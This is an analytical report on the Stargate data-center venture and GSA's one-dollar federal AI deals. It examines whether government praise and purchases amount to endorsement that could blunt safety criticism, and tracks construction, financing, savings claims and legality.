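# Stargate and the one-dollar federal AI deals as state endorsement of AI companies

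## What counts as state endorsement of an AI company?

Stargate is a venture to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, the first full day of his second term. He appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment company; and Larry Ellison of Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank said the venture intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The US government was not one of the initial shareholders, which they listed as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

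The one-dollar deals began on August 6, 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, for a year. Each agency would pay one dollar, which GSA (2025) called a "nominal fee". In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson gave the earlier price as $191 per user per year. The agreement was part of OneGov, a program GSA had launched in April so that the government could bargain with each technology supplier as a single customer (GSA, 2025). The day before the deal, GSA had added ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1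 per year* (2025). All three suppliers are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other companies soon offered nominal-price deals too. In 2026 GSA announced a successor to OpenAI's offer, at half price and with charges for actual use, to start that October.

### Five kinds of government support

A government can do at least five things for a company: praise it, buy from it, subsidize it, ease rules for it, and certify its product. These differ in what they cost the public, and even more in what an outsider can learn from them about the company.

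Praise requires no spending or testing, and officials offered plenty of it at both events. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) introduced Altman as "by far the leading expert, based on everything I read" and called the three executives' presence an honor to the country. In August, GSA's acting head, Michael Rigas, thanked OpenAI for its partnership, and Josh Gruenbaum, who ran the agency's buying arm, urged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead.

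The federal government made a purchase in August, but Trump announced no federal contract with Stargate in January. A purchase usually gives some evidence of what the buyer values, because the buyer could have spent the money elsewhere, but a one-dollar purchase gives much less. An agency that signs up at that price shows that it thinks ChatGPT is worth trying, and perhaps worth training staff to use. We don't know whether it would have paid $191 per person.

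Neither Stargate nor the ChatGPT deal was a federal subsidy. Stargate's founders promised their own and their investors' money, and OpenAI gave the government a discount on ChatGPT, though it may well have expected to get something in return.

Easing rules was the most concrete thing Trump offered Stargate. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and Trump promised to help "a lot through emergency declarations" so that the companies could build power plants on their own sites. That help is worth money to a builder even without a direct payment from the government. The day before the Stargate launch, within hours of taking office, Trump had also revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on the safe development of AI, as Just Security notes. That decision covered the whole industry and was not part of Stargate, but anyone watching the launch could connect the two. The ChatGPT deal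 made buying simpler for agencies but did not change any rules about how OpenAI builds or tests its models.

Certification means that an official body has checked a product and found that it meets a standard. It is the only kind of support that would directly address a safety concern, and neither the Stargate announcement nor the one-dollar deals included it. Neither Trump nor GSA reported that anyone had examined OpenAI's models for dangerous behavior. The closest federal program, FedRAMP, authorizes cloud services after reviewing their data security, but it does not assess whether a model is dangerous.

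So Stargate received praise and a promise of easier rules. OpenAI's August deal brought it praise and a token sale.

### Endorsement, legitimacy and safety criticism

State endorsement is a public act by government that signals approval of a company, whether or not it involves a payment. This definition is deliberately broader than the one federal law uses, because the effect of an endorsement depends on what people think the government is saying.

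The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (1992) forbid federal employees to use their office to endorse "any product, service, or enterprise". The two main exceptions allow an employee to promote a company where a statute gives the agency that job, and to confirm that a company has met an agency's standards or earned recognition under an agency program. The rules give the example of a Consumer Product Safety Commission member, who may not appear in a television commercial for a former employer's appliance and say that the commission has found it safe. For this purpose, the definition of "employee" excludes the president and vice president, so Trump could say things about Altman on January 21 that might have gotten a civil servant in trouble.

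Procurement rules also distinguish buying a product from endorsing it. The Interior Department's *Subpart 1403.5* states that award of a contract "does not signify endorsement of the supplies or services purchased". GSA's standard clause, *Restriction on Advertising* (1999), bars a contractor from referring to its contract in advertising in a way that suggests that the White House or any other part of the government prefers its product. GSA's *Subpart 503.5* gives the clause's aim as preventing "the appearance of Government bias". These rules are slight evidence that officials expected the public to read a federal contract as a recommendation, since they would otherwise have had little reason to write them.

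GSA's purchase of ChatGPT was not an endorsement by the legal standard. The announcement that came with it does fit the broader definition, because senior officials commended the seller and called its product "best-in-class". Some of this praise is routine for GSA, which also described an office software deal with Google as a "landmark agreement" when it launched OneGov. Readers learn little about any one supplier from praise that an agency gives to all of them. It is less routine for a president to single out one company's chief executive as the leading expert in the field.

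Legitimacy is a general belief that an organization's conduct is proper and that it has a rightful place in society. *Organizational Legitimacy*, a research review by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), defines it as an organization's "perceived appropriateness" to a social system, judged by that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. The review distinguishes legitimacy from reputation, which is how favorably people regard an organization. Plenty of people dislike their bank without thinking it should be closed, and a company might be widely admired while a growing number of people wonder whether anyone should be allowed to do what it does.

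Safety criticism is public argument that a company's AI development or deployment is dangerous or inadequately controlled, such as an accusation that OpenAI released a model before testing it properly. Complaints that a Stargate site will drain the local water supply and doubts about whether SoftBank can find the money may hurt the same companies, but they are not safety criticism. A town's decision to block a data center over electricity bills is therefore very little evidence about whether people still listen to warnings of dangerous AI.

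### Why approval matters to the people applying pressure

Critics outside a company have few ways to make it change. They cannot fire anyone or withhold a permit, but they can make the company look bad and hope that customers, employees, investors or lawmakers react. Tyler Johnston, who campaigned for farm animals before turning to AI, writes in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that such campaigns use public awareness and corporate reputation "as a lever" to change a company's incentives.

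A company generally gives way to campaigners when it expects holding out to hurt it more than conceding. Switching to cage-free eggs, for example, costs a food company a known and fairly modest sum, so a moderate amount of bad publicity can be enough to make it switch. Government approval could change this calculation by making bad publicity less damaging. A worried customer or nervous recruit who hears that an AI company is reckless can weigh that against the fact that the president stood beside its chief executive, or that federal agencies use its product every day. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman 1995), a standard work on the subject, treats repairing legitimacy as a separate task from gaining or maintaining it, and official approval is an obvious way to repair it.

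Johnston also worries that campaigns can easily push companies to improve their image rather than their conduct. If that is right, a government's public approval is attractive to a company under pressure because it improves the company's image without requiring any change in how the company tests its models.

There is reason not to put too much weight on this, though, because companies may have far more to lose by conceding to campaigns over AI than over eggs. A frontier AI company may believe that delaying a model for safety would give a rival an enormous market, and could therefore refuse a campaign's demands even without any government endorsement.

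### The claim, step by step

The claim that state endorsement shields AI companies from safety criticism is really four claims in a row:

1. The government acts publicly in a company's favor.
2. The company gains legitimacy from the act.
3. Critics of the company come to look like opponents of the nation.
4. Their criticism loses force, so that fewer people believe it or those in power find it easier to ignore.

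The government's action is beyond dispute, but any gain in legitimacy depends on the audience. Deephouse and colleagues list the state among the commonly studied sources of legitimacy, along with the media, the professions, the courts and public opinion, and these sources can disagree. For example, someone who distrusts Trump may think less of OpenAI after seeing Altman at the White House.

Critics of an AI company can look unpatriotic only if the company's project looks like the nation's project. Statements about Stargate and the one-dollar deals could give that impression. Trump named China as a competitor and said that the money behind Stargate would normally have gone there. OpenAI and SoftBank promised "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". Rigas said that the government's own use of AI was critical to showing that the United States leads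 the world. These statements come close to the China-race argument, which holds that the United States must not slow its AI companies because China would then take the lead, but they don't make that argument themselves. Trump didn't attack people who worry about AI when he introduced Stargate, and GSA's release didn't mention them. Evidence that critics have been made to look unpatriotic would have to come from what officials, companies and lobbyists have said about them elsewhere.

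The hardest part to establish is that endorsement weakens criticism, because nobody can observe how the same criticism would have fared without the endorsement. Causation may also run the other way, since criticism can drive government support away. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, the management scholars Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner found that when activists boycotted companies, politicians returned a larger share of those companies' campaign contributions, Congress invited them to appear less often, and the government awarded them fewer contracts. The finding applies only loosely here because it concerns boycotts, not warnings about AI. Still, a company may have gained a president's endorsement because its critics had already failed to do it much harm. In that case, counting the endorsed companies that came through criticism unhurt would not show whether the endorsement protected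 them.

### The case for the government

On a rival view, Stargate and the one-dollar deals need no special explanation, because voters elect governments partly to make the country richer, and promoting a promising industry is an ordinary way to do that. Biden did some of this too. Just Security reports that a week before leaving office, he signed an order to lease federal sites for AI data centers. Federal ethics rules also allow promotion where Congress has asked for it. In one of their examples, a Commerce Department officer may explain to Spanish officials the advantages of buying from an American telecommunications company that is bidding against five European ones.

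The case for equipping federal staff is simpler. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) argued that public servants deserve the best technology available, and cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees using ChatGPT saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. That figure may be flattering, since the seller chose it, but even a third of that saving would be a good return on a dollar. GSA's Laura Stanton later explained that agencies had wanted to try new tools before committing to a lengthy purchase, which is sensible for a buyer. GSA had also put three competing companies in its catalog, which looks more like backing an industry than favoring one company.

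Most of this persuasively defends the government's conduct, but it does not settle what effect that conduct has, because a proper act can still improve a company's image. In an example from the ethics rules, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency may sign a letter confirming that an oil company's refineries comply with federal air standards, even knowing that the company routinely shows such letters in television commercials that portray it as a "trustee of the environment for future generations". The letter in that example is at least based on air measurements.

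## What did the president endorse in Stargate, and what has been built?

Trump opened the launch and then invited Ellison, Son and Altman to speak. Trump, the only speaker not putting money into Stargate, described it as the largest AI infrastructure project in history, and as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" and create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". The founders were more careful. In their written announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank said that Stargate "intends to invest" that sum over four years, and they promised hundreds of thousands of jobs without giving a date. Son, speaking after the president, called $500 billion a goal and said that investment of the first $100 billion would begin immediately.

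Ellison said that work had already begun in Abilene, Texas, where ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up, and that the number would grow to 20. He spoke mostly about medicine, describing AI that reads health records, blood tests that find cancer early, and vaccines designed for a single patient's tumor. Son predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was coming "very, very soon", and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had thought solvable. Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era". When Trump asked him about medical research, he said that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. None of the four mentioned any danger from AI. The reporters didn't either, and their only question about AI was whether Trump would keep Biden's order on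 federal land for data centers.

All three executives gave Trump credit for the project. Ellison told him it would be "simply impossible" without him, Son said the partners would not have decided to do it "unless you won", and Altman said they could not do it without Trump. Son also explained the $500 billion figure. He said he had promised Trump a $100 billion investment a month earlier, Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and he had now come back with $500 billion. Trump, however, said that Stargate came on top of Son's earlier pledge.

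Trump and the companies praised each other. Trump read out a line calling Stargate a "resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential under a new President" and told the room that the companies had written it.

### What the government contributed

The launch was the government's most visible contribution. Trump seemed to see it as something companies wanted from him. He said he had told some investors to announce their plans by themselves, that he preferred a White House event for people he respected, and that many others "would like to do it this way".

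Trump promised practical help with energy and land. He offered emergency declarations for on-site power plants, a day after declaring a national energy emergency. He also said he would keep Biden's order on federal land and make building "as easy as it can be". Neither he nor the founders announced a federal grant, loan or loan guarantee.

The day before, he had also revoked Biden's AI safety order. Just Security points out that the promise to do so had been in the Republican platform since July 2024.

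The energy promise addressed a real problem, because a new data center can wait a long time for a connection to the electricity grid. At least three of Stargate's seven main sites avoid the wait by using their own gas plants, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the AI research group Epoch AI. But a president does not control all the permits such a plant needs. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview Newsletter that the state gave the key approval for the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in November 2026. The permit allows 620 gas engines, up from 210, which would have supplied less than half the power the campus needs. Texas had stopped approving such plants for the two months before that, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state had new safeguards. Federal emergency powers may have sped up some other site,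 but the developers of this campus, the larger of the two still unfinished in Texas, depended on the state for approval.

### Who was supposed to own it and pay for it

The founders described a single company in which SoftBank would be responsible for finances, OpenAI would be responsible for operations, and Son would be chairman. The technology partners were Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the chip designer Arm. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI alone would use the data centers.

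When Stargate launched, its partners still had to raise much of the money. Two days later, Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that part of the first $100 billion would be debt that SoftBank would have to raise from outside lenders. SoftBank and OpenAI were the largest equity investors in that first round, and Oracle and MGX had also contributed. The partners expected existing and new investors to provide the remaining $400 billion. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said publicly that the partners didn't have the money, and Altman said Musk was wrong. Both had a point, since the partners had a plan to raise the money but had not yet raised all of it.

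Son told the audience that the partners had signed their agreement on January 20, so Trump was vouching for a company that had formally existed for about a day.

### The construction record

Both the plans for Stargate and its site in Abilene, Texas, are older than the company. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's report on the launch, The Information described a $100 billion plan by OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2024 that included a supercomputer called "Stargate", due in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record compiled from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, says crews began clearing land for the first two buildings in May 2024, almost eight months before Trump took office. Data Center Dynamics thought the site was probably an existing Oracle project, on a campus that Oracle leased from Crusoe, a data center developer.

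In July 2025, Brown and Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal that the new company had not completed any data center deals in six months, and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over basic terms, including where to build (*SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*, 2025). The short-term goal had shrunk to building one small data center in Ohio by the end of the year, according to Data Centre Review (*OpenAI/Softbank 'Stargate' project stalls, pivots to single Ohio data centre*, 2025).

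OpenAI was making faster progress outside the joint company. That same July it agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of additional capacity, in a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years. A gigawatt is somewhat more power than the city of San Diego uses on average.

In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites. Their joint release, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites* (SoftBank, 2025), put Stargate's total at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years, including projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. The partners said they were ahead of schedule and would secure the full "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" they had made in January by the end of 2025. But neither the January statement nor the four men's remarks at the White House included a figure in gigawatts.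 "Securing" the commitment also means only signing agreements to build. A company can sign $500 billion of agreements in a year, but the construction would take longer.

The same release no longer described Stargate as a company but as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform", in effect a brand for data centers that other firms would build and mostly own. At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In February 2026 The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relayed a report by The Information, which cited three people involved, that the joint company had never hired any staff and was not developing any data centers. The Decoder added that OpenAI had tried to build its own data centers, could not get the financing, and had gone back to Oracle and SoftBank for separate deals with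 each. If that is right, the "new American company" that Trump told people to write down in their books has built nothing. The data centers that carry its name came about through other contracts.

One of those contracts soon fell through. The September plans had included a possible 600-megawatt expansion next to the Abilene campus. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the companies had dropped it after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" and said it had completed the leasing for its 4.5 GW commitment. Tom's Hardware noted that this did not address whether the companies had dropped the expansion. Crusoe settled the question within three weeks by saying that Microsoft would take over the neighboring project, which OpenAI had declined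 to pursue, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had decided to put that capacity elsewhere. This was a setback for the Abilene campus more than for American data centers in general, since another company wanted the site immediately.

Epoch AI published its survey of all seven sites in April 2026. Three are in Texas (Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County), and the others are in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Together they should exceed 9 GW by 2029, close to New York City's peak electricity demand. Epoch AI estimated at the time that four of Abilene's eight buildings were running, for a total of 0.6 GW, but this was too high. A few days later Oracle posted that 200 MW were operational in Abilene, and Epoch AI's later record shows only two buildings running that month, with about half the capacity it had first estimated.

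None of the other six sites had capacity running, though five had visible construction, mostly foundations and steel frames. In Lordstown, Ohio, SoftBank had said in September that a data center was on track to open in 2026, but the satellite images showed some cleared land and no large-scale data center construction, and the town had banned future data centers. The partners had also said that Lordstown and Milam County could reach 1.5 GW between them within 18 months, or by about March 2027. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* reported that the Milam County site still had no power online and projected that it would not be finished until the end of 2028. Dates have slipped, but Epoch AI judged overall in April that the full program was "more than pure ambition" and could still be complete by 2029.

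OpenAI kept announcing larger projects. In July 2026 it added a planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia, where it has tried to head off local opposition (Collins, 2026). In August it signed a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. Deutscher (2026) reports that the site will have at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant, while Lilly (2026) puts the campus itself at 8 GW. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028 and construction to last through 2032, well past both Son's four years and Trump's term.

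The financing of the Ohio campus is very different from the plan announced at the launch. Nvidia, which will sell the chips and has a strong interest in OpenAI's growth, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the space. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any loss of value, up to $105 billion. Oracle is also carrying a lot of the risk. Tom's Hardware reported in March that the company had more than $100 billion in debt to fund its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it brought in.

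By late 2026 Abilene was complete or nearly so. On September 10, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk said that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts. Oracle gave no date for them, so the estimate is based on how long an earlier building took. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Abilene third among the AI data centers the group tracks, behind one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and xAI's Colossus 2.

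These figures are for "IT power", the electricity that the computers alone can use. Cooling and lighting add 20% to 40%, so Abilene's 824 MW correspond to about 1.2 GW for the whole campus. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true number.

None of the other sites seems to be as far along. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed that site as under construction in September, with a projected date of late 2028. The Shackelford County campus was well underway in October, according to Thomas, but it did not get permission for most of its power plant until November. Earlier that month, Democrats had swept the midterm elections, which raised fears of tighter scrutiny for data centers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite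 Midterm Sweep* (2026). Radar Digital, a smaller outlet, reported in *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) that the company was discussing whether to revise how much capacity it expects next year, which is compatible with Friar's statement.

### Promises and results

| | Promised | In place by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 billion "immediately" and $500 billion within four years | About $31 billion at Abilene, by Epoch AI's estimate, plus an unknown amount at unfinished sites |
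| Power | No figure at the launch; 10 GW according to the partners in September 2025 | About 1.2 GW at Abilene, including cooling |
| Jobs | Over 100,000 "almost immediately" (Trump); "hundreds of thousands" (OpenAI and SoftBank) | No count, only forecasts |

The money row understates Stargate's progress. Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus cost $31 billion, including the chips, but that figure leaves out what the builders have spent on foundations, steel and equipment elsewhere. Spending on a data center also comes late, because the chips are expensive and go in at the end. The gap is still very large. By November, about 21 of Son's 48 months had passed, and the completed part of the program came to around 6% of $500 billion. The first $100 billion was supposed to be spent immediately, but it is hard to see how it could have been, because the company that was going to spend it had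 not signed a deal by July.

Stargate looks slightly further along when measured by power. Abilene has about an eighth of the 10 GW that the partners later named, and the CoreWeave projects, which Epoch AI's seven-site survey leaves out, may add some capacity. If the other sites open when Epoch AI expects, most of the capacity will arrive in 2028, just before Trump leaves office.

The promise about jobs is the weakest of the three. In September 2025 the partners expected over 25,000 onsite jobs from three new Oracle sites and an Abilene expansion they later abandoned, plus tens of thousands more nationwide. For the Ohio campus, OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. The onsite forecasts add up to about 62,500 jobs, spread over years and mostly temporary, because data centers take far more workers to build than to run. The forecasts don't cover every site, so the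 eventual total could well pass 100,000, but the jobs did not come "almost immediately".

### Did the president's backing make a difference?

Everyone agrees that Trump gave Stargate publicity, but they disagree about whether he gave it anything more. One reading is that the companies brought private plans to the White House to please a new president and get attention. Another is that his support brought partners, permits and speed that the venture would otherwise have lacked.

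Abilene fits the first reading very well. The developers cleared the land, designed the buildings and started construction while Biden was president. Ellison told Trump that the project would be impossible without him, and within about a minute described ten buildings already under construction. The campus doesn't seem to have gone up unusually fast afterwards. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers have typically taken two to two and a half years to get from land clearing to a gigawatt, and Abilene took about 29 months to reach roughly that size. There are few such data centers to compare it with, but any speedup from federal help was too small to show.

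The second reading has to rest on what came after Abilene. In their September 2025 release, the partners said that Trump's leadership and policies had made the work advance "more quickly than expected" and had helped attract more partners. By then they had reviewed over 300 proposals from more than 30 states. Trump may also have affected the size of the plan. In March 2024, The Information described it as a $100 billion project with Microsoft. By January 2025 it was five times as large, and SoftBank, Oracle and MGX were paying alongside OpenAI. Son may have been telling the truth when he said that SoftBank would not have decided to invest if Trump had lost.

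Still, the partners' testimony is weak evidence, because they had good reason to flatter a president who could help or hurt them, and they did not say which of his policies had sped up which site. The 300 proposals are also weak evidence, because state and local officials compete hard for large investments and would have made plenty of offers to a company offering to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, even without a White House launch.

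The lenders' behavior is more informative because they had money at stake. If Trump's support had made Stargate look like a safe investment, OpenAI should have found it easier to borrow. Instead, it reportedly failed to finance its own data centers in the year after the launch, and the Ohio campus went ahead with a guarantee from Nvidia that could cost the chipmaker tens of billions of dollars. Trump's support may have got OpenAI meetings it would not otherwise have had, but it did not persuade lenders and landlords to rely on OpenAI's promises alone.

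The two larger data centers in Epoch AI's ranking also fit poorly with the second reading, since neither was part of what Trump launched on January 21. Amazon and xAI built them, which suggests that a company could build at this scale without being part of the Stargate launch. Both companies built under the same president and could benefit from the same energy policies, so the comparison can't show that those policies were useless.

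The first reading is better supported for what has been built so far. It is too early to say for the sites due in 2028, and clear evidence that a federal order got one of them power sooner would be a good reason to reconsider.

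## How did the one-dollar deals work, and what replaced them?

A federal agency that wanted ChatGPT for a dollar ordered it from Carahsoft, a company that resells software to governments, rather than signing a contract with OpenAI. The agency placed the order under a contract that Carahsoft already held with GSA.

That contract is part of the Multiple Award Schedule, the GSA catalog that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had joined the day before the first deal. The trade publication MeriTalk describes the schedule as a long-term, government-wide contract through which agencies buy commercial products from pre-approved vendors. A listing makes a product easier to buy but doesn't make it cheap. Agencies would previously have paid a catalog price of $191 per user for ChatGPT Enterprise.

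GSA negotiated a nominal price with each supplier through OneGov. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it added that price to Carahsoft's existing contract as a modification. In November 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first AI company to sign directly with GSA, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

No agency had to take any of the offers. On its *OneGov IT* web page, GSA tells government buyers that they can choose the product that suits them but must follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes and documenting that they gave suppliers a fair opportunity. Courts and congressional offices could also get Claude for a dollar, but GSA told them to order it through their own purchasing contracts.

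Once an agency had ordered, GSA had little further involvement. A person involved in the suppliers' talks with GSA told FedScoop that when something goes wrong, agencies "call us; they don't call GSA". A reseller executive thought the publicity had made people overcomplicate OneGov offers, since each is "like any other line item" in the catalog.

The Department of Health and Human Services was the first to take OpenAI's offer. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, according to a GSA official cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). If all those orders were at the nominal prices, the suppliers' combined revenue from them was little more than $120.

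| Supplier | Price | Start | End | Who could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | $1 per agency | August 6, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | Executive branch |
| Anthropic (Claude) | $1 per agency | August 12, 2025 | October 31, 2026 | All three branches |
| Google (Gemini) | $0.47 per agency | August 21, 2025 | February 2027 | All federal agencies |
| xAI (Grok) | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | September 2025 | March 2027 | All federal agencies |
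| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | November 2025 | March 2027 | All federal agencies |

GSA's *Buy SI*, a page the agency updated on November 25, 2026, lists the end dates for Google, xAI and Perplexity ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new name for AI). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* reports that OpenAI's offer was limited to the executive branch. Several end dates have moved. Anthropic's was originally August 10, 2026, and Google's went from September 30 to November 15 and then to February. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that GSA also removed Anthropic from the catalog early in 2026, during the company's conflict with the administration. GSA had listed it again by August.

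Anthropic matched OpenAI's one-dollar price, and each supplier after that charged less. Each lower price gave the supplier something new to announce. The companies can't have been competing to save the government money, because no buyer cares whether a year of AI for a whole department costs 47 cents or 42.

### One dollar per agency or per user?

GSA's 2025 announcement gave Anthropic's price as $1 per agency. By August 2026, GSA was listing the same offer as "$1 per User", and news reports repeated this, including *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). An agency of 10,000 people would pay $1 under the first price and $10,000 under the second.

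The reseller's order guides are the best evidence of the price, because Carahsoft was the only company that could sell the dollar offer through GSA's catalog. Its *OneGov Initiative*, from when the deal was due to end on August 10, 2026, lists Claude as "priced per organization". *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a later Carahsoft guide with the September 30 end date, also gives a "price per organization". GSA's page showed the same September date but listed the price "per User". The seller's version is more likely to be right, and GSA probably made a mistake on its website that reporters then repeated. The price may have changed for the final month, but even a dollar per person would have been a token price.

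According to the order guides, the one-dollar offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, although the same guides promised "the company's frontier models". Customers who wanted Opus, the larger model, had to get it another way. OpenAI's offer included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. People could do real work with the products in these offers, but an agency that came to rely on them would have had a reason to want the more expensive version.

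### How much did the government save?

When it announced OpenAI's successor deal in September 2026, GSA said that OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 per employee.

Whether $400 is reasonable depends on what those employees' agencies would have paid without the deals. One complaint against the deals, summarized in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025), puts what companies typically pay for AI tools at $20 to $35 per user per month. That comes to $240 to $420 a year, so GSA's $400 is near the top of the commercial range. It is also more than twice the $191 price listed for ChatGPT in the government's own catalog before the deal.

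Take an agency with 10,000 employees that pays a dollar for all of them. Its saving could be any of these:

| What the agency would otherwise have bought | Saving over one year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 licenses at $35 per month | $4.2 million |
| 10,000 licenses at $20 per month | $2.4 million |
| 10,000 licenses at $191 per year | $1.91 million |
| 2,000 licenses at $191 per year | $382,000 |
| Nothing | None |

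The agency pays one dollar for the same product in every row. The last two rows are the most realistic for many agencies, because few organizations buy an unfamiliar tool for every employee at full price. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, told FedScoop that a deal is good only if the buyer needs the product and pays less than it was prepared to pay. By that standard, a license the agency would never have bought saves nothing, although its user may still find it useful.

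At $191 each, licenses for all 3.5 million employees would have cost about $669 million, less than half of what GSA claims to have saved. GSA doesn't explain its method in the announcement. It may have counted some people more than once, since HHS staff, for instance, had both ChatGPT and Claude. It may also have included other AI products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which OneGov offers free for the first year. Also, not everyone with access to a tool uses it. OpenAI, which had the best-known product, reported just over a million users across federal, state and local government combined.

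The government paid almost nothing and got something of value. But the $1.4 billion is an estimate of the discount from a price that the government was probably never going to pay, so it isn't a measure of money left over in agencies' budgets.

### What the suppliers got

Most obviously, the companies gained users. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations now use Claude, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. After a year of drafting memos with one chatbot, people know its quirks, have saved their work in it and have told colleagues how to use it. A rival has to offer something noticeably better to get them to switch.

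The suppliers also learned how much AI the government would use when it was nearly free. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected suppliers to use data from the promotional period to set renewal prices. He thought this would benefit the government by making prices more transparent. The data is at least as useful to the suppliers, who can see which agencies would miss the product most. The suppliers did not necessarily get training data, though. According to Carahsoft's guide for agencies, Anthropic will not train on what they put into Claude for Enterprise.

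Another benefit is goodwill with the administration and with other customers. FedScoop notes that the deals followed months of effort by technology executives to improve relations with the Trump White House and influence policy. In GSA's release on the first deal, Altman said he was proud to be "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan", the administration's program for speeding up AI. Axios (2025) noted at the time that the government's use of AI can influence how other industries use it. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement takes advantage of this by advertising a series of government successes. In one, a federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and fix, in about two days, a serious vulnerability that human testers had missed the month before.

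The suppliers' costs are not public, but the deals may well have cost them less than a conventional sales campaign to reach the same people. Most employees given a new tool use it lightly, and the dollar offers excluded or limited the most expensive models.

### Is a token price legal?

Federal law bans agencies from accepting "voluntary services" (section 1342 of title 31 of the US Code), except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress passed the original version in 1884, after agencies that had used up their budgets let people work without pay and those people then asked Congress for the money. The ban protects Congress's control over spending, so the key question is whether someone could later demand payment.

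For this reason, government lawyers have long distinguished voluntary services from gratuitous ones, for which the provider agrees in advance that it has no claim to payment. Agencies may accept gratuitous services. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and rules on contract disputes, applied this reasoning to event planners who organized agencies' conferences for free and earned their money from others. It found no violation.

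The one-dollar deals look safer than that because they had a written contract and a price. OpenAI can't later charge HHS for HHS staff's use of its software in 2025. It hoped to sell more later, but that doesn't entitle it to payment. Access to software is also probably not the kind of service Congress had in mind.

Selling below cost is legal too. GAO has repeatedly let fixed-price contracts stand even though the winner offered to do the work at a loss, since the company bears that loss and the government only has to satisfy itself that the company can deliver. The risky version of this is known in federal purchasing rules as "buying in", where a company offers a price below its expected costs and plans to make up the loss afterwards through changes to the contract or follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The rules don't prohibit buying in, but they direct contracting officers to guard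 against it, for example by getting prices for later years at the start.

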